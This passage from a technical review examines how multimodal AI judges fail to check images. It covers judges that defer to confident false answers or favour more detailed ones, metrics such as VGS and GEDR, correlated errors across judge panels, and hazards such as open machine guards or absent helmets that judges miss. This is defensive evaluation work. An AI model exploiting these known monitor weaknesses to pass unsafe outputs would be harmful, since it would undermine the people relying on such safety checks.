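Brown and colleagues suggest that contrastive features miss fine detail, and that a language model that already relies on text cannot easily reshape them. This is the study's best evidence against contrastive pretraining, but they tested no other pretrained encoder in this setting. A captioning or self-supervised encoder might also have fallen behind, in which case the cause would lie in joining two separately trained parts. The design without an encoder did worst, with 39.8%.

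### Visual information gain

A model can get better at predicting the text that goes with images without getting better at seeing. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, separate the two with a measure called visual information gain. They compute a model's average loss on the same text three times: with the real image, with the image cut into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The differences are

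total gain = L(grey) − L(real)

global information = L(grey) − L(shuffled)

layout information = L(shuffled) − L(real)

The last two always add up to the first. Global information is what the model gets from the squares regardless of their order, such as colours and textures. Layout information depends on how the squares are arranged, so most reading requires it. Whether the yellow mesh panel covers the opening of the press would also be layout information if the panel is larger than one square.

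Ge and colleagues trained a 323-million-parameter language model twice, once with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder and once with no encoder. The table gives the results on document images, in nats per token.

| Model | Loss, grey image | Loss, shuffled image | Loss, real image | Global information | Layout information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen SigLIP 2 | 1.75 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| No encoder | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

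With shuffled images, the models with and without an encoder had almost the same loss, so the encoder's advantage on real documents came almost entirely from layout. The same was true for most other kinds of image. The encoder also affected accuracy on digits that the model had to read from a document. With the encoder, replacing a grey image with the real one raised accuracy from 62.4% to 89.9%. Without an encoder, it raised accuracy by at most 3.4 points at any model size tested.

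The encoder-free model's loss on documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training, but replacing the image with a grey one never raised the loss by more than 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from learning patterns in the documents' language. A developer who watched only the loss could mistake this improvement for progress in reading the documents.

The result also complicates the case against contrastive training. SigLIP 2, whose training includes a contrastive loss, gave the model more than ten times as much information about document layout as it had without an encoder. An encoder trained this way clearly captures some of an image's spatial arrangement, not just its textures. But this evidence mostly concerns text, which captions often repeat.

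Ge and colleagues also trained SigLIP 2's architecture from random weights, together with a smaller language model. After 8 billion tokens, it had 0.007 nats of layout information on documents, compared with 0.018 nats for a model without an encoder. They conclude that in this early phase, the encoder's contribution comes from its pretrained weights, not its architecture. Brown and colleagues found that pretraining was unnecessary, but the smallest budget in their main comparison would be enough to train a much larger language model on about 56 billion tokens of text. The two results are compatible if a new encoder needs more training before it helps. Ge and colleagues also didn't count the training that SigLIP 2 had already received.

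The studies disagree more directly about the earlier finding that models with and without an encoder perform equally well when both start from scratch. Ge and colleagues cite it, but Brown and colleagues attribute it partly to a low learning rate for the encoder. When they lowered their own encoder's learning rate to a hundredth of the normal rate, most or all of the encoder's advantage disappeared.

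Encoder-free models learn layout with enough training. On the same documents, Gemma 4 12B and two other public encoder-free models had 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP on small images, had 0.19. Within the Gemma 4 family, a larger model with an encoder had 0.20 nats more than the encoder-free one when both used about 260 image tokens.

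### How much the objective still matters

These results are strong evidence that contrastive pretraining doesn't determine what the system can see if the encoder keeps learning along with the language model. In that case, changing the pretraining objective moves average scores by only a few points.

The results are much less informative about encoders that stay frozen, as Gemma 3's did. Of the four encoders, Brown and colleagues froze only the contrastive one, which lowered scores by 2.0 points on average and by 3.7 on text and charts. The study therefore can't show how much the pretraining objectives themselves differ in what they preserve. It also doesn't cover judges that score images by similarity, which may have no later training to repair a contrastive encoder.

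Joint training is also limited by captions. Brown and colleagues' models compute no loss on image tokens, so the encoder learns only from the language model's text-prediction loss. For an encoder trained from scratch, this is effectively a captioning objective with a larger decoder.

Every design in the study learned from the same machine-written captions of one or two sentences. The captioning instructions covered the main subject first, then key objects, attributes, actions and context, but not what was absent. If these captions rarely mention guards, all the designs could share a blind spot and still get equal scores. The self-supervised encoder is a partial exception, because its pretraining used no text, but it then went through the same joint training.

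Averages can also hide a failure that matters for a judge. Suppose 1% of benchmark questions ask whether a safety device is in place. If a new encoder lowered accuracy on these questions from 100% to 50%, the average would fall by only half a point. Brown and colleagues' tables highlight every score within one point of the best, so the old and new encoders could look equally good.

The models were also small, with at most 6.4 billion parameters in the language model, and joint training used images of only 224 by 224 pixels. Larger models might use weak visual evidence better, or might learn guards from the few captions that mention them. Pretraining and joint training also used the same images, so Brown and colleagues don't rule out that a released encoder could help by adding knowledge from other data.

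A developer choosing an encoder for the press judge should therefore give little weight to the encoder's average score or the name of its training objective. A more useful test would swap encoders in the same judge and compare pair accuracy on photographs that differ only in the guard. If every encoder fails, adding training text that describes the guard is more promising than trying another objective on the same captions.

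## How judges weigh the image against the text they are judging

A judge that can detect an open guard may still approve an answer claiming that the guard is closed. Unlike a model that only answers questions, a judge reads someone else's answer, which usually describes the image confidently. An answer stating that "a closed mesh guard protects the operator's hands" supplies the detail the judge should be checking, and the judge can accept it without visual evidence. Current models write well even when they are wrong, so an answer's style gives the judge little warning of errors.

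### Misreading the image and deferring to the answer

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, study judges that reward plausible answers that contradict the image. They call this perceptual judgment bias and distinguish two kinds of error. In the first, the judge misperceives the image, so it doesn't notice the answer is wrong. In the second, it perceives the image correctly when asked about it directly, but still fails to score the correct answer above the wrong one.

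To distinguish misperception from deference to the answer, the researchers took correct answers and changed one visual claim in each, such as a colour, a count or a position, while leaving the reasoning intact. The judge then compared the original answer with the altered one. Whenever it failed to prefer the original, the researchers asked it the visual question on its own. They counted the error as misperception if the judge answered this question incorrectly, and as deference if it answered correctly. The table gives the results as percentages of all comparisons.

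| Judge | Correct | Misperceived the image | Deferred to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after the new training | 85.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

Deference accounts for 54% of Qwen's errors and 60% of Flex-Judge's. This is consistent with the probing studies, which found that the image tokens contained the relevant evidence in most errors about simple attributes. The split is approximate because a judge that misperceives the image may still guess the right answer to the direct question, and its error is then counted as deference. The direct question also points the judge to the detail, so some errors counted as deference may come from judges that never checked the detail while judging, rather than from judges that checked it and then followed the text.

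Untrained judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time when the altered answer contained both a wrong visual claim and bad reasoning, but their accuracy dropped by over 10 points when only the visual claim was wrong. A test set full of answers that are bad in several ways will therefore overstate how well a judge checks the image.

The training remedy uses about 3,000 sets of three answers: one correct, one with a false visual claim, and one with both a false visual claim and faulty reasoning. The judge has to rank them in that order. The reward is 1 for the correct order and falls by a third for each swap of neighbouring answers needed to reach that order, so the reverse order gets 0.

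After this training, Flex-Judge's error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. Deference dropped by almost half and misperception by less than a third, which is consistent with the training mostly changing how the judge uses the visual information it has. But the researchers created the errors used for testing in much the same way as those used for training. On a broader benchmark of human preferences, accuracy on pairs without ties rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%.

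A comparison using 10,000 training examples also suggests that the altered answers account for only part of the benefit. Training on ordinary preference data raised the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores from 0.404 to 0.454. Training on pairs built from the altered answers raised it to 0.458, and training on rankings of all three answers raised it to 0.476.

### The pull of the more informative answer

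A false answer is especially persuasive when it offers more detail than the true one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, asked the question directly, replied that the picture doesn't reveal the name.

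Zou and colleagues first measured how much judges gain from having the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human preferences between answers, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, a harder set, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%. None of the six models gained more than about 4 points on either benchmark.

The small gain doesn't prove that the judges ignored the image, because accuracy can stay the same while many individual verdicts change. Khanbayov and Kurban counted these changes on other sets of questions. Four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was replaced with a blank one, but only 57% when it was replaced with an unrelated one. Four general-purpose open models showed the opposite pattern, changing 24% of their verdicts with a blank image and 41% with an unrelated one. A judge that reacts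 more to a missing image than to a wrong one may be responding mainly to whether there is an image, so removing the image is a poor test of whether a judge uses what the image shows.

The second part of the study is more informative. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which of two answers was more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed. They then defined informativeness bias as

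accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when people preferred the less informative one

For GPT-4o as a judge, this gap was 59.0 points (85.3% − 26.3%). In the second group, it chose the more informative answer about three times out of four, so its accuracy was far below the 50% expected by chance. Only 32% of the benchmark's pairs belong to this group, so the overall score of 66.5% looks tolerable. When the researchers balanced the two groups, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

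A preference for length explains only part of the bias. When the paired answers were nearly equal in length, the bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues' benchmark includes an extreme test of length bias, which pairs a correct one-line answer with a long, well-structured but wrong chain of reasoning. They report that length bias persists in small models and specialized judges, and that proprietary models share these weaknesses.

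Some of the preference for detail comes from the instructions, which asked the judges to consider helpfulness, depth and level of detail as well as accuracy. The human annotators had the same instructions but weighed these criteria differently. People may also prefer a less informative answer for reasons unrelated to the image, such as rambling in the other answer. The claim that judges favor answers they can identify as false rests on individual examples. Park and colleagues' direct questions are better evidence because their results are quantitative.

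Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, needs no training. The judge first corrects each answer against the image, replacing false claims and removing unsupported ones. It then merges the corrected answers into one reference text and compares the original answers with that text. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which the judge uses its own answer to the question as the reference. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge in percent.

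| Method | Overall | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

The simpler method made the judge reject true details that its own answer left out. BIRCH avoids this because its reference text covers everything the two answers mention. BIRCH roughly doubled the time per judgment for the one model timed. GPT-4o still scored below chance with BIRCH on the pairs where detail was misleading.

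BIRCH also depends on which visual details the judge can detect. LLaVA-1.5, with its older CLIP encoder, improved only from 56.2% to 59.5%. If a judge can't distinguish an open guard from a closed one, it will leave "the guard is closed" in the reference text, and the reference will support the false answer.

### How judges compare with people

The top score on *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal judges, was 72%, shared by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), is harder and includes generated images. For each of four tasks, it has 1,000 pairs of responses on which human experts agreed more than 90% of the time. The judge has to choose the response that people preferred. It judges every pair twice, once in each order, so always choosing the first response scores 50%.

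| Judge | Generating an image | Editing an image | Mixed text and images | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | about 80 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.7 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored some 20 points below the agreement among people on the first three tasks, which was between 95% and 96%. It dates from late 2025, so the best judges today probably score higher. Gemma 3 4B, the model behind the press judge, scored close to chance. The press judge's developers trained it further for content safety, so this score doesn't predict its safety verdicts, but it suggests that a small model needs such training before it can judge anything.

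In the reasoning task, some responses include pictures, such as a sketch drawn while working toward the answer, and the judges favoured them. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports separately on pairs in which only one response had pictures. GPT-5 chose correctly 88% of the time when the response with pictures was right and the other was wrong, but only 40% of the time when the text-only response was the right one. The figures were 81.5% and 13.5% for GPT-4.1, and 87% and 72% for Gemini 3 Pro. Each figure comes from just 100 pairs, but the gaps are far larger than chance would produce. Added pictures, much like added detail, seem to make a response look better supported whether or not it is.

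For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues ran nine multimodal judges on every candidate pair before collecting human preferences, and discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. A pair on which all nine judges confidently chose the wrong response would therefore have been discarded. This makes the benchmark good at ranking judges on contested cases, but it may leave out errors that current judges share.

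### Missing the edit or ignoring the image

A preference benchmark can't establish why a judge was wrong. A more direct test is to change the image so that the correct verdict changes, keep the text fixed, and check whether the judge's verdict changes to match. Khanbayov and Kurban show that a judge may score low on this test either because it doesn't use images at all or because it uses them but fails to detect this particular edit.

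Suppose the pressure gauge on the press reads 40 in the photograph, and the judge receives a written chain of reasoning about it. Version T of the text correctly gives the reading as 40. Version F is identical except that it gives the reading as 70. The developer then edits the photograph so that the gauge reads 70, which makes F true. As a control, the developer also re-saves the original photograph in a way that slightly changes the file but not the scene.

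The Verdict Grounding Score, VGS, uses only the text F:

VGS = Δflip − Δnull

Here Δflip is the share of cases in which the verdict on F changes when the edited photograph replaces the original, and Δnull is the same share for the re-saved photograph. VGS is 0 for a judge that ignores images and 1 for a judge that always gives the right yes-or-no verdict.

The second measure, GEDR, is the rate at which the judge detects the visual error by scoring T above F on the original photograph. It requires no edited image. If T and F are equally plausible as text, a judge that ignores images will prefer F as often as T, so its GEDR can't exceed 0.5, and frequent ties will lower it.

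The two measures are linked by how accurately the judge reads the gauge. Let π₁ be the share of original photographs for which the reading behind its verdict is correct, and π₂ the same share for edited photographs. The derivation needs three assumptions:

- The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading matches the number in the text, and a match always gives a more favourable verdict.
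- The judge applies the same scoring rule to T and F, so that only the image can separate them.
- When the judge misreads the original gauge, it never lands on exactly the false number, 70.

On the original photograph, the judge scores T above F exactly when it reads 40. It follows that GEDR = π₁. The text F never matches the original photograph, by the third assumption. It matches the edited photograph whenever the judge correctly reads 70, and the verdict then changes. So Δflip = π₂, and VGS = π₂ − Δnull. Subtracting this from GEDR gives

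GEDR − VGS = (π₁ − π₂) + Δnull

or, rearranged,

π₁ − π₂ = GEDR − VGS − Δnull

The left side is the edit-miss rate, or how much less accurately the judge reads edited images than original ones. All three quantities on the right come from the same set of tests. If the edit doesn't make the gauge easier to read, VGS can't be higher than GEDR, and a judge that uses its images well can still have a low VGS.

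### One judge on 100 charts

Khanbayov and Kurban applied the test to nine judges and four datasets. One dataset, ChartQA, has charts whose bars they could redraw at different heights. On 100 of these charts, the open model LLaVA-OneVision had a VGS of 0.21, a GEDR of 0.65 and a Δnull of 0.03.

The judge preferred the true text in 65 of 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.56 to 0.74, above the limit of 0.5 for a judge that ignores images, so the judge appears to use the chart at least sometimes, although the VGS alone suggests that it mostly ignores it. The edit-miss rate is 0.65 − 0.21 − 0.03 = 0.41. Since Δflip is 0.21 + 0.03 = 0.24, the judge read the bar correctly in 65% of the original charts and 24% of the edited ones.

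A newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a VGS of 0.61, a GEDR of 0.72 and a Δnull of 0 on the same charts, so its edit-miss rate was only 0.11. GEDR was higher than VGS in all 18 combinations of judge and dataset with at least 100 examples. In the median combination, the judge acted on 54% of the edits it should have been able to read.

It isn't clear why edited images are harder. Some edits may be too small to notice, although larger changes to the bar didn't reliably change more verdicts. The judge may also perceive the new value and let the text override it. The identity can't separate these cases because the "reading" in its derivation is whatever value the verdict ends up using.

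### The case of Llama 3.2 Vision

The ScienceQA images are maps of the United States with one state highlighted, and the text names that state's capital. Llama 3.2 Vision scored the true text higher every time (a GEDR of 1.00), but its verdict never changed to match an edit (a VGS of 0.00). An auditor who looked only at VGS would have rejected the model as blind.

The researchers started with 48 maps but removed those whose false answers were easy to rule out without the map, which left only 22. Judges with no image still detected up to 64% of the remaining errors, more than the assumptions allow. Even so, the perfect GEDR is unlikely to be due to chance, because a judge with a 64% success rate would get all 22 right about once in 18,000 tries.

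By the identity, the edit-miss rate is 1.00 − 0.00 − 0.00 = 1.00, which would mean that Llama read every original map correctly and every edited map wrongly. That is implausible, and a further check suggests a different cause. The judge gives a numerical score, and VGS counts a change only if the score crosses the cut-off between a favourable and an unfavourable verdict. Llama's average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 when the map changed, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off. Its verdict also stayed the same when the map was blank or came from another question. GEDR compares two scores directly, so it also detects changes that don't cross the cut-off.

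Llama's result is therefore good evidence that a VGS of zero doesn't prove blindness, but not that the judge missed the edits. The same mismatch could widen the gap between GEDR and VGS for other judges that give numerical scores. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing scores in both tests.

The other small dataset, MathVista, has 16 examples and a different problem. Three of the four judges checked gave correct texts ending in "yes" about 7 to 9 points out of 10, but gave equally correct texts ending in "no" only 3 to 5. This violates the assumption that the scoring rule doesn't depend on what the text claims.

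The third assumption fails whenever a detail has only two possible values, as in MathVista and in HallusionBench, one of the two larger datasets. For example, if a guard can only be open or closed, a judge that misreads a closed guard will always read it as open. The identity then no longer gives the edit-miss rate, but GEDR still measures how well the judge reads the original photograph.

### Testing the press judge

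For the press, a developer could take equal numbers of photographs of open and closed guards and write two explanations for each that differ only in the guard's position. The judge scores both explanations, first with the photograph and then without it. If it prefers the true explanation clearly more often with the photograph, it is using the image. The numbers are equal because a judge that always favours "closed" could score well if most of the guards were closed.

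If the photograph makes no difference, the developer can ask the judge about the guard directly, without the explanation. If the judge answers correctly for both photographs in a pair, it can perceive the guard but gives the text more weight, and Park and colleagues' training or a procedure like BIRCH might help. If the answers are wrong, the developer can next probe the patch tokens.

A judge with a good GEDR may still choose badly among many answers. When Khanbayov and Kurban gave eight judges a larger set of candidate texts for each ChartQA chart, the judges picked one with a false visual claim between 11% and 71% of the time. Neither VGS nor GEDR reliably predicted which judges would do this most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest such choices despite having the lowest GEDR on these charts, 0.21. Eight judges are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer who uses a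 judge to select outputs should still test selection directly.

### Whether a panel of judges helps

A voting panel could correct these errors if its members made different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were no images. For each of 1,000 items, the most common choice among 100 people counted as the correct answer.

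Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

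The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of this may reflect ambiguous items rather than shared mistakes, since people often disagreed about them too. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 judges. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure for the full set to 1.94, and it was 1.99 when they chose between two answers on a text-only preference benchmark. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

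Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different developers (0.39) than between models from the same developer (about 0.44). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar but milder result for ten open models, which together were worth 3.51 independent judges. In the same paper, two judges trained from the same Qwen model with the same method but different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Shared components therefore seem to make errors more alike, though these two judges shared far more than an encoder.

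No published study appears to measure how much sharing a vision encoder, with everything else different, raises the correlation between judges' errors. The effect probably depends on the kind of error. If the shared encoder doesn't capture the guard, judges with similar language priors will all answer "closed". If the encoder does capture the guard and the judges are deferring to a persuasive answer, giving each judge a different encoder won't help much, because they all read the same text.

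An average correlation can also hide a blind spot that the whole panel shares. Suppose two judges each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 photographs. Ten of the photographs show open guards, and both judges miss all ten. Their other 90 errors fall independently among the remaining 990 photographs, so they share about eight of those by chance. The correlation between their errors is only 0.09, and by Kohli's formula the two are worth 1.83 independent judges. Because the panel looks diverse despite this shared blind spot, a developer needs to calculate the overlap in errors separately for each kind of hazard.

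## Hazards and harmful content that a judge would miss in a single image

The strongest models of late 2026 have good enough vision that a judge built on one would get most photographs right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some of them about images. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

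Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. But each of the five best models solved every group of variants at least some of the time, so these errors are closer to lapses than to blind spots, and a second look would catch some of them. However, the groups test broad skills, such as counting objects and identifying colours, so a model could do well on all of them and still have a blind spot for something as specific as an open guard.

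Scores like these depend heavily on how researchers choose the questions. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter screen, keeping questions that three people had all answered correctly and then removing those that models had mastered. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6% on the remaining 2,876 questions, even though it needed only one right answer in three tries at each question. *HumanSightBench* is useful for finding which kinds of detail models still get wrong, but neither score shows how often models err on ordinary photographs.

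### Judges tested with planted errors

Checking someone else's answer is a different task from answering, and two recent benchmarks test it by planting known errors. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Qwen3.5 in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They had a model alter good answers to questions about images, for example by saying that a book was on top of a table instead of under it. People then separated the real errors from the harmless changes.

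The judges scored the original and the altered answers separately. With a plain instruction, the score stayed the same for 32% to 44% of the answers with a real error, depending on the judge. For generated pictures with a planted error, it stayed the same for 46% to 55%.

Even these results may overstate how well the judges detect errors. Scores for the text answers changed in 56% to 68% of cases with a real error, but also in 50% to 57% of cases where the change was harmless. Many apparent detections may therefore be responses to changed wording rather than to the error. When the judge scored several aspects separately, such as accuracy and clarity, its scores changed for more of the real errors, but also for more of the harmless changes.

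When the judges compared the two text answers side by side, they failed to pick the correct one in only 13% to 23% of cases. But they also chose one answer over the other in 82% to 87% of the pairs that people considered equally good, so a bias toward the original wording may explain some of this success. A safety judge that receives a single photograph also usually has nothing to compare it with.

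The second benchmark, *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested seven judges on answers meant to help blind and low-vision people, who could be injured if an answer misses a hazard. The answers describe video clips of outdoor walks, indoor scenes and hands handling objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one or two faults from a list of 12 types into correct answers. One altered answer omits a seating area and falsely states that the path is safe.

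The judge had to name the type of fault and could make two guesses. For answers with one fault, GPT-5.4 was right 52.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9%. The five open models, all small, scored between 14.9% and 24.6%, compared with 16.7% for two random guesses. Naming a fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these scores probably understate how often the judges notice a fault. When GPT-5.4 had to choose between a correct answer and a faulty one, it picked the correct one in both orders 65.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

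Both proprietary judges had the most trouble with responses that omitted important visible information, contradicted an earlier statement, or gave a definite answer when the image was too unclear for one. A judge can find a contradiction without looking at the image, so vision can't be the only problem.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve the judge by giving it the output of tools that detect objects, estimate depth and track movement, and by leading it through the list of faults in stages. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2 to 6 points, depending on the kind of clip. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 29.8% with both changes, 25.9% without the tools and 21.1% without the staged procedure. The staged procedure helped more than the extra visual evidence, which suggests that much of the loss comes after the encoder.

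Neither benchmark reports separate numbers for most of the hazards that matter here, so predictions about those hazards have to be based on how encoders learn and whatever measurements exist.

### The state of a small part

An open guard and a red traffic light are both small parts that can be in one of several states, but a judge may miss them for different reasons. Captions seldom mention guards, so training does little to make an encoder record their position. An encoder should have learned to tell red from green, because captions often name colours, so the main risk with the traffic light is its size. When Gemma 3 resizes a photograph 3,584 pixels wide, a lamp 30 pixels across shrinks to less than 8 pixels, about half the width of a patch.

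Newer models still make errors about states. On average, the generative models that Basappa and colleagues tested failed on more than a third of the pairs about state. In HumanSightBench, the best score on states and attributes was 66.7%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 60.0%. All the scores in that category are multiples of one fifteenth, so it probably has only 15 questions, too few for a meaningful ranking.

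None of these figures is specific to machines or traffic lights. The prediction is fairly firm for a frozen encoder that receives small images, because both causes apply: low resolution and the lack of captions. For a large model that receives full-resolution images, only the lack of captions remains, and it is unclear how much that matters. A judge would also need a sequence of images, rather than a single photograph, to tell whether someone opened the guard before or after the press stopped.

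### Left, right and orientation

Models used to be bad at telling left from right. A judge with this weakness could approve a medical report that puts a tumour in the wrong lung. *Your other Left!* (2025) reports that models fail to identify relative positions in medical images. An expert review in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists confusing left and right among typical errors.

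In a chest X-ray, the patient's right side appears on the left of the image. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) tested whether models could mark structures on medical images. GPT-5.5 never chose the wrong side, while GPT-5.1 and GLM-4V-Plus did so on about three quarters of the relevant queries. Guessing would produce errors about half the time, so the higher rate suggests that these two models could tell the sides apart but usually applied the wrong convention.

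In *MedGround* (2026), a judge model filtering training examples made from chest X-rays made the same mistake and wrongly rejected some that mentioned left or right. Reminding it of the left-right convention raised its acceptance rate from 88.95% to 97.22%. That rate doesn't show whether the judge also accepted more examples with the wrong side. But the reminder was a single sentence and couldn't have supplied missing visual evidence, so most of the wrong rejections were probably a utilization failure.

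Simple left-right relations now seem to be a solved problem for the best models. Li, Koh and Du found that the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 already captured them. In *FlowBench* (2026), which covers scenes where something moves, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of the questions about relations, including left and right, compared with 87.2% for people. The model and the people answered different subsets of the questions, so the model's lead is only indicative.

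Models still make errors on harder questions about orientation. GPT-6 Astra scored 56.5% on HumanSightBench's questions about relative orientation and changes of viewpoint. In one example, a cartoon fox faces the viewer but looks to the left. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, answered in all three tries that the fox was looking at the viewer. A judge could make the same mistake about a driver who faces the road but is looking at a phone.

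Depth is another weak point. *TuringSpace* (2026), which has models solve interactive puzzles on a screen, attributes 57.1% of the failures to misreading the screenshot. Misjudged depth was the leading cause of failure for every model, at 34% to 46% of the total. A judge checking a workplace image for hazards could similarly misjudge whether a person is within reach of a machine or several metres behind it.

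### What is absent

A hazard can come from something missing from the picture, such as a worker's helmet. Captions rarely mention missing objects, and the contrastive models that Kamath and colleagues tested scored below chance on absence, partly because they ignored the word "not".

When safety equipment is missing, the image often contains visible evidence of it. A worker without a helmet has visible hair, and a press without a guard has an exposed tool. A policy worded as "bare head" may therefore work better than one worded as "no helmet". The change should help similarity scorers most, since they compare the image with the words of the policy and handle negation badly. This is an inference from how the models failed, and a developer could easily test it by running both wordings on the same photographs.

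Some hazards come from a missing object, which leaves no visible trace. If a fire extinguisher is missing, the image shows only a wall, and the judge has to know that an extinguisher should be there. A better encoder can't help unless that knowledge comes from the policy or the language model.

Judges of text face a similar difficulty, because every statement in an answer can be true while the answer leaves out the staircase directly ahead. To catch the omission, a judge has to make its own list of what matters in the image and compare it with the answer. Omitted evidence was among the hardest faults in VIABLE, even for GPT-5.4, and this is the best evidence from a safety setting on how judges handle absence. But this result concerns omissions from an answer, so it doesn't establish how often a judge would miss a bare head.

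Current models still have trouble recognizing when something is absent from a simple picture. Kelly and colleagues report that models from several providers answered incorrectly when asked how many mugs had no steam, although that question also requires counting.

### Number

Safety rules often set limits, such as how many people can be on a lifting platform, but captions seldom give exact numbers. Counting was by far the models' weakest skill in HumanSightBench, where the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, got 27.5%. In an earlier round of testing, 61.8% of the counting questions were not solved by any of the eight models, even with three tries each.

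One of these questions asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer is 106, but GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, and answers across four models ranged from 16 to 171. In their written reasoning, the models described going through the picture by coordinates, which looks methodical but didn't lead to the right total. So a judge's detailed explanation of how it counted is weak evidence that the count is right.

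Few safety checks involve 106 objects, and smaller numbers are easier to count. Even the old LLaVA-1.5 usually counted up to four objects correctly. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next usually failed on ten objects in a tight row, although a classifier could recover the number from its patch tokens. We can therefore confidently predict that a judge will miscount crowds or stacks of pills, but it will usually be right about three workers on a platform.

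An object detector that returns a number could take over this part of the check if the objects have a common name and don't overlap much.

### Who does what to whom

Contrastive models make little use of word order. A moderation filter that scores pictures by their similarity to text descriptions would therefore give a picture nearly the same score for "a police officer hitting a protester" as for "a protester hitting a police officer".

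The encoder may still represent who is holding the baton. BLIP did better on swapped captions when it used its decoder than when it compared single image and text vectors, so a generative judge should make fewer of these errors.

The recent evidence is limited. GPT-6 Astra scored 60.0% on HumanSightBench's questions about actions and interactions, and Qwen-3.8-Max scored 90.0%, but every score in that group is a multiple of 10%, so the group seems to have only about ten questions. None of this evidence comes from real moderation. The prediction is well supported for similarity scorers but little more than a guess for current generative judges.

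### Small and peripheral objects

Resizing can remove a small object before the encoder processes the image, averaging can blur what remains, and the pooled vectors of CLIP-type models favour the centre of the image. The most relevant measurements come from radiology, where a dangerous lesion can be tiny.

Chen and colleagues had models draw boxes around structures in 418 queries. They measured each box's overlap with the correct one as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average overlap of 0.24. A box always placed in the centre of the image scored 0.10, and two models specialized in medicine scored lower than that. Only 17.9% of GPT-5.5's boxes had an overlap of at least 0.5. For small targets such as nodules, models tended to draw boxes around a whole organ or a quarter of the image. In one example, every model missed a small lung tumour.

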